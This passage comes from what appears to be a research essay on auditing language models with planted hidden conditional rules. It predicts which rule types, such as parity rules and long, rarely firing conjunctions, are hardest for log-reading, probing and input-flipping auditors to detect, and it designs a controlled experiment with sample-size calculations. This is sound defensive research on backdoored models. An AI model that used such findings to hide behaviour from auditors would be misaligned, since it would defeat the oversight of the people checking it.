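At depth 4, relevance patching helped the auditor name many more of the right fields but barely improved its predictions. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit at any depth.

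Ten examples are too few for the deeper trees, however well the auditor reasons. A depth-4 tree has 16 endpoints, and ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of them on average. Someone who knew every question in the tree would still have to guess the answers at the other endpoints, and would be right about 74% of the time overall. A program that searched only decision trees for ones that fitted the examples scored just 58%. The results therefore show that complex rules need more examples, but give little evidence about whether they are harder to work out once the examples are available.

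Depth is also an imperfect measure of complexity. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the car models. Zhong and colleagues had assigned answers to the endpoints at random, so some questions did not affect the answer. Ten of the 20 depth-2 rules and two of the 20 depth-3 rules depended on only one field. Among rules of the same depth, auditors did better when a single field came closer to reproducing the rule. The rank correlation was 0.76 for the auditor with only ten examples.

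The depth-3 models may already contain the six types. If every question splits the inputs evenly, a depth-3 tree has eight equally common endpoints, and the 40% to 60% limit means exactly four must be "yes", as in the 1961 design. If each field also has the same cutoff throughout the tree, the 180 depth-3 models should include about 15 rules each of Types I and II, 62 each of Types III and V, 21 of Type IV, and 5 of Type VI (parity). The match is only approximate because cutoffs can differ between branches. The models are public, so sorting them by type would be an easy first test, though five parity rules are too few to support strong conclusions.

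Zhong and colleagues did not score detection, and their auditors could not choose which inputs to test. They name adaptive testing as a natural next step.

### Predictions for the six types

Suppose a researcher plants the six types of rule as policies over the three features of the running example, and the inputs also have 17 irrelevant features. All 20 features are independent, and each is present in half of the inputs, so every rule fires half the time. The models follow their rules consistently.

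The table gives a measure of difficulty for four auditors. The flipping auditor starts from a random input, flips all 20 features one at a time, and repeats this from new inputs until flipping each relevant feature has changed the answer at least once.

| Type | Literals | Correlation: relevant features that stand out | Flipping: average tests to expose all relevant features | Language model: separate possibilities to state | Linear probe: best accuracy before the model combines the features |
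|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 of 1 | 21 | 1 | 100% |
| II | 4 | 0 of 2 | 21 | 2 | 75% |
| III | 4 | 2 of 3 | 70 | 2 | 88% |
| IV | 5 | 3 of 3 | 70 | 3 | 100% |
| V | 6 | 1 of 3 | 56 | 3 | 88% |
| VI | 10 | 0 of 3 | 21 | 4 | 75% |
| **Expected trend in difficulty** | | uneven | reverses for parity | rises | uneven, then flat |

For an auditor who looks for correlations, difficulty should depend on how much each feature reveals by itself. In Type IV, the presence of any relevant feature raises the rate of bias from 25% to 75%, so the auditor should detect all three. In Types II and VI, the rate is 50% whether or not any single feature is present, so the auditor should miss both rules, even though they differ in length. An auditor who also compares pairs of features should find Type II but still miss Type VI, the parity rule.

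The flipping auditor should find parity as easily as a one-feature rule, because flipping any relevant feature always changes the answer. Types III and IV take more than three times as many tests, because no single starting input reveals all three features. For example, if a Type IV rule requires at least two of the three and the input has A and R, adding L does not change the answer. Once the auditor knows the three features, it has at most eight combinations left to test.

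Stating a rule should get harder for a language model as the rule gets more complex. The number of separate possibilities probably predicts difficulty better than the number of literals, because it mattered more in the experiment on exact rule recovery. GPT-4's trouble with exclusive-or suggests that Type II will be harder than Type III, although both have the same number of separate possibilities. Parity might be easier than predicted if the model tries "an odd number of these" as a rule. In one audit of a car model, the auditor proposed an odd-number rule, but two of the rule's three fields were wrong and it predicted only 47% of answers.

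For a linear probe, the differences between types should disappear in the layers after the model has combined the features.

Averaging these auditors' results into one "audit difficulty" score would hide the predicted trends, because a rising trend for one auditor could cancel a falling trend for another.

### Predictions for longer conjunctions

Adding a condition to a conjunction lengthens the formula and makes the rule apply to fewer inputs. The next table again assumes 20 independent features, each present in half of the inputs, and rules that only require features to be present.

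| Conditions | Rule fires on | Random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fire | Log length expected to contain nine biased conversations | Accuracy of reporting "no hidden rule" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 18 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 36 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 23 | 72 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 144 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 | 288 | 96.9% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 576 | 98.4% |
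| 7 | 1 in 128 | 382 | 1,152 | 99.2% |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 766 | 2,304 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 1,533 | 4,608 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 9,216 | 99.9% |

Nine biased conversations are usually enough for someone reading a log to identify the conditions. An irrelevant feature has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing in all nine, so the features that all nine conversations share are almost certainly the required ones.

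Each extra condition doubles the work for auditors who wait for the rule to fire. After the first biased answer, the flipping auditor needs 20 more tests, regardless of the number of conditions. Longer rules should be somewhat harder for a language model to state, but adding a condition should increase the difficulty less than adding a separate alternative would. A linear probe can separate any conjunction, but each added condition leaves fewer biased examples for it to learn from.

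As the last column shows, if a study measures only how well auditors predict the model's answers, the longest conjunctions will look the easiest to audit.

A researcher could separate the effect of a rule's length from the effect of how rarely it fires by making the features more common in the test inputs. A conjunction of three features fires half the time if each is present in 79% of inputs, and a conjunction of ten does so if each is present in 93%.

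### The Game of Hidden Rules

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed the Game of Hidden Rules, which offers a model for this kind of comparison. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (2022) explains that researchers can control each aspect of a rule and find out which aspects make the rule hard to learn. Jacob Feldman, who tested the 41 rule types on people, has co-authored later studies that use the game.

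The player clears coloured pieces from a six-by-six board by moving them one at a time into buckets at the four corners. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts, based on a piece's shape, colour or position, or on earlier moves.

*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) tested about 25 people on each rule and ran two learning algorithms 50 times each. A random move had a one in four chance of success under all four basic rules, so no rule was easier to satisfy by luck. A person counted as having learned a rule after ten correct moves in a row, which would happen by chance about once in a million attempts.

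People found the four rules about equally hard. Only one of the six pairs of rules differed significantly in difficulty for them, while all six did for both algorithms. The hardest rule for the algorithms was matching each shape to a bucket, which Pulick and colleagues attribute partly to how they encoded the board.

Later experiments support that explanation. In *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 18 rules with two encodings. One encoding mapped where each colour and shape appeared on the board, and the other listed each piece with its properties. Rules about position were easiest with the map, while matching colours or shapes to buckets was among the easiest tasks with the list. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*. The order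 of difficulty for the same rules therefore depended on how the board was encoded for the learner.

Pulick and colleagues also made some rules more permissive. For example, one version of a rule that required players to use the buckets in clockwise order let every second move go anywhere. The algorithms found all the permissive versions easier, but people found the permissive versions of rules about move order harder. Pulick and colleagues suggest that people had fewer rejected moves to show them when a guess was wrong. A hidden rule that fires more often could likewise be easier to detect but harder to state.

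The game doesn't test detection, because players know there is a rule. It also scores players on correct moves, not on whether they can state the rule. But audits could borrow an idea from the 2025 paper, which proposes a set of reference rules for measuring the abilities of people and AI systems. A shared set of planted rules with known difficulty would let researchers compare auditors across studies.

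### A decisive experiment

An experiment on language models could test complexity separately from rarity, vocabulary and training:

1. **Plant the six types in copies of one model.** For each copy, draw three relevant features at random from a list of 20. Use the same draws for every type, so that no type gets more noticeable features.
2. **Train every copy in the same way**, with all eight combinations of the relevant features equally common.
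3. **Train two kinds of control.** One always behaves normally. The other learns from examples that show the unwanted behaviour at random half the time, so it misbehaves as often as the planted models but has no rule to find.
4. **Check what each model learned** before the audit, and grade reports against the learned rule.
5. **Vary what auditors can use.** Some read logs, some choose their own tests and some examine the model's internals. Tell half of each group which three features matter.
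6. **Ask two questions.** The auditor says whether the model has a hidden condition, then gives a single statement of it.

Identical training may be hard to arrange. When Wang and colleagues retrained the car models with a different method, their default settings worked for all 20 depth-1 rules but for only 7 of the 20 depth-4 rules. They used other settings for the rest. That suited their purpose but would be a problem here, because training method alone had a large effect in AuditBench. It would be better to find settings that can plant a parity rule and use them for every type of rule. The researchers should also report how many models failed to learn each type of rule, since the ones that succeed may be unusual.

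The check on what a model learned should cover each combination separately, because a model could be wrong on 40% of one of the eight combinations and still score 95% overall. The check should also include lookalikes of each feature. When Delaunay gave models a rule about code words, even Clef-27B was right on only 76% to 78% of the lookalikes. Models often responded to longer words that contained a code word, such as "velvetwood".

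Scoring can follow Liu and Yang, whose auditor reported flaws in a form that a program could check, and who fixed the judging rules before any audit began. Here the program would compare the auditor's stated rule with the model's behaviour on all eight combinations. Partial agreement isn't enough, because a one-feature guess is right on six of the eight for Types III, IV and V. Detection needs a separate score that accounts for how often the auditor also reports a condition in the controls, since Wang and Mannby's audit produced false alarms.

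To measure the effect of rarity, the researchers could repeat the experiment with an extra condition that every rule requires and that holds in 1% of inputs. All six types of rule would then fire on one input in 200. The researchers could measure the effect of complexity by comparing types at the same firing rate, and the effect of rarity by comparing the two versions of each type. The second comparison would also include the small effect of adding a condition.

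### How many models the experiment needs

Suppose auditors can identify 80% of Type III rules but only 50% of parity rules. The standard calculation for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of models needed for each type:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates, 0.65. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 38.5, so the experiment needs 39 models per type, or 234 for all six types, plus the controls. That is far fewer than the 720 models in *Pando*.

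Detecting a smaller gap, such as 80% versus 65%, would take 138 models per type. The researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance, because testing all 15 pairs of types, with a standard correction for multiple tests, would raise the number needed from 39 per type to 71.

These must be separately trained models, because repeated audits of a few models can't show how the auditor would do on others with the same type of rule. Wang and colleagues ran the same auditing method five times on one depth-3 car model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a depth-1 model, all five runs scored 100%. Repeating an audit averages out the variation between runs, but anything peculiar to the model, such as an unusually noticeable feature, affects every run.

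If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same model, then m runs on each of k models are worth about this many independent observations:

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five runs on each of eight models and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same model, the 40 runs give about as much information as 13 independent runs. Wang and colleagues handled this sensibly by combining five runs into a single score for each model.

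### Results that would refute the transfer

The most reliable finding from human studies is that Type I is the easiest to learn and Type VI (parity) is the hardest, even compared with other types that use three features. The fairest way to test whether this applies to audits is to use auditors who know the three relevant features and must state the rule, since their task is closest to the laboratory task. If they identify parity as often as Types III to V, the human findings don't carry over to audits even under favourable conditions.

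Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough to show this. With 39 models per type and a 65% success rate for both, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 21 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 175 models per type.

The other possible results would refute narrower claims:

- **Parity is harder only when auditors know the relevant features.** Human learning would then predict the last step of an audit, but finding the features would decide which audits fail.
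- **Auditors who choose their own tests find parity more easily than Type III.** The human order would be wrong for them, as the flipping calculation predicts.
- **Log readers find Type IV easier than Type II.** Formula length would then be a worse predictor than how much each feature reveals by itself, because Type IV has the longer formula.

A flat result for linear probes on late layers would not refute the transfer, because it is expected either way.

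Complexity could also have a real effect that is too small to be useful. If audit success varies far more among models with the same type of rule than between types, knowing a rule's complexity would help little in predicting whether a particular audit will find it.
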